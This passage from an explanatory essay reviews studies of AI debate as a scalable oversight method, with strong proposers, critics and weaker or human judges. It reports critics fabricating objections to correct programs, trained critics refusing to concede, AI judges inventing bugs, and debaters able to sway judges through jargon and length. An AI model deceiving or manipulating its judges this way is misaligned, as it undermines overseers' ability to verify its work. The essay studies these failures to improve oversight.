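Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. A strong model, acting as proposer, wrote an answer. The same model, acting as critic, decided whether the answer was right and argued for that view. A weaker model then gave the verdict. Both debaters could win if the answer was right and the critic said so. Neither was trained for the debate, so the critic was more like a second examiner than an opponent.

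The answers were programs or solutions to visual logic puzzles, and the researchers could check both automatically. For comparison, the judge also gave verdicts after hearing only the proposer defend its answer. The table shows how often the judge was wrong in each case and two error rates for the critic, calculated from the published counts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge's errors without a critic | Judge's errors with a critic | Right answers the critic attacked | Wrong answers the critic approved |
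|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 19.2% | 8.3% | 1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 30.3% | 19.3% | 3% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 19.5% | 12.1% | 5% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 18.1% | 16.9% | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 23.6% | 22.4% | 16% | 37% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. It helped mainly by exposing wrong answers. In the larger Qwen pairing, for example, wrongly accepted answers fell from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent of all verdicts, while wrongly rejected ones stayed at about 3.5 per cent. The benefit in that pairing roughly halved when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

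The critics seldom made up objections to correct answers. Elasky and colleagues found them doing so in 0.8 to 1.7 per cent of all puzzle debates and 3.0 to 10.7 per cent of programming debates. In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updated a counter, and concluded that the program would fail. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the trace.

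By contrast, the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained to win rejections had almost stopped conceding by the end of training. Some of this difference may be because the other critics were free to agree, but it may also be because they were not trained. A critic trained to win might learn to exploit a fairer rule too. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some early trials and found no improvement over having no critic.

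Letting the critic agree also has a drawback. As the last column shows, these critics approved between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers, often because they accepted the proposer's account of the problem and checked the answer against it. A critic rewarded only for rejecting answers would at least have kept looking for a flaw.

### Judges who check and judges who summarise

The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which was true of three of the five. In the other two, the critic was no better, so its criticism could do little to help the judge.

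The judge also had to check what the critic said. On one programming problem, the proposer's code had to decide whether a tree with a given number of nodes could have a certain total size. The critic pointed out that the code accepted totals that were too small. The judge tested this on a tree with three nodes, where the smallest possible total is five, saw that the code accepted a smaller total, and correctly rejected the code. Without the critic, the same judge had worked through the examples supplied with the problem and approved the code.

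On another problem, the critic correctly objected that the code failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote in a table of test results that the code had a special rule for zero, but it had no such rule. The judge approved the wrong answer with 99 per cent confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had an AI model review how judges reached their correct verdicts. With a critic present, judges in the successful pairings did their own checking in at least 91 per cent of the cases reviewed. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic and 16 to 31 per cent with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 61 to 67 per cent without a critic and 25 to 53 per cent with one. These two judges summarised the critic's statements when they should have tested them. Nobody compared the AI reviewer's labels with a person's, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is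 large.

A judge ordered to find its own counterexample may invent one. In one case, the proposer and critic both correctly described how a program worked, but the judge overruled them by citing a bug that didn't exist. A better rule might let the judge report that it found no problem after a specified check. Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding critics for testable objections, such as an input that makes a program fail, and asking the judge to name the check that would best distinguish the two sides' accounts. Before relying on debate, a developer could use a small sample with known answers to test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

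At least with untrained debaters, nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique, and further exchanges between the debaters added little. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

### Human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people who already had opinions. They recruited 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether particular claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, using sources the researchers supplied.

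The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, with a gain of about seven points in each group. When they heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, their accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

In the single-adviser sessions, about half of the judges who began with the right answer and then heard only the case against it changed their minds, including 60 per cent of those with mainstream views. In the debates, where the other model defended the right answer, only about 13 per cent of judges with mainstream views who began with the right answer ended with the wrong one. Schmid and Betsch had similarly found, in experiments on vaccination, that leaving an attack unanswered did the most harm. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

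In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported similar results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* for less familiar claims about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of their participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with a single adviser. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so part of the gain after debate may be a drift back towards chance.

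When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' verdicts in groups and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not help. In panels of identical AI judges, discussion that had to end in agreement reduced accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent.

Debate had mixed effects on individual AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is no better than chance. Carro and colleagues point out that the AI judges probably knew many of the facts already. In that case, they had little to learn from debate, but a persuasive wrong argument could still mislead them.

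Human judges have weaknesses that a trained debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that changes in presentation, such as added jargon or length, moved 369 people's verdicts on detective puzzles by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### From mathematics to disputed science

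Training a critic on disputed science could have worse results than training one on mathematics. A competition problem has one correct answer, and a single real error often shows that a solution fails. In a dispute like the one over smoking, every study has some real weakness, so a critic rewarded for rejection would have less need to invent one. The judge would have to weigh those weaknesses, which is harder than checking whether a step is valid.

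The fabricated objections in Elasky and colleagues' study were rarer on puzzles, where anyone could test a claimed rule against several worked examples, than on programs, where the judge had to trace the code without running it. This suggests a further difficulty, because someone judging a dispute about epidemiology usually can't rerun the studies either. Obfuscated arguments, whose errors even the critic can't find, would make checking harder still.

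Some of the rules should carry over to other subjects better than the accuracy figures do. In any subject, a judge can limit the length of objections, let the defender reply and check specific criticisms, though the best word limit for mathematics may be far too short for a dispute about 30 studies. Kenton and colleagues say the most important thing they don't yet know is whether the benefits extend to questions without checkable answers.

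The studies of people used scientific claims, and their results are encouraging. But the debaters had not practised persuading the judges, and the claims were short statements with known answers. None of the experiments described here had human judges decide a scientific dispute involving a critic trained to get claims rejected.

Researchers could test this by simulating 20 imperfect studies of an imaginary drug, so that they know its true effect and no model has read about it. They could then train a critic to win debates about the drug, and see whether people who judge all 20 studies together resist the critic better than people who judge them one at a time.
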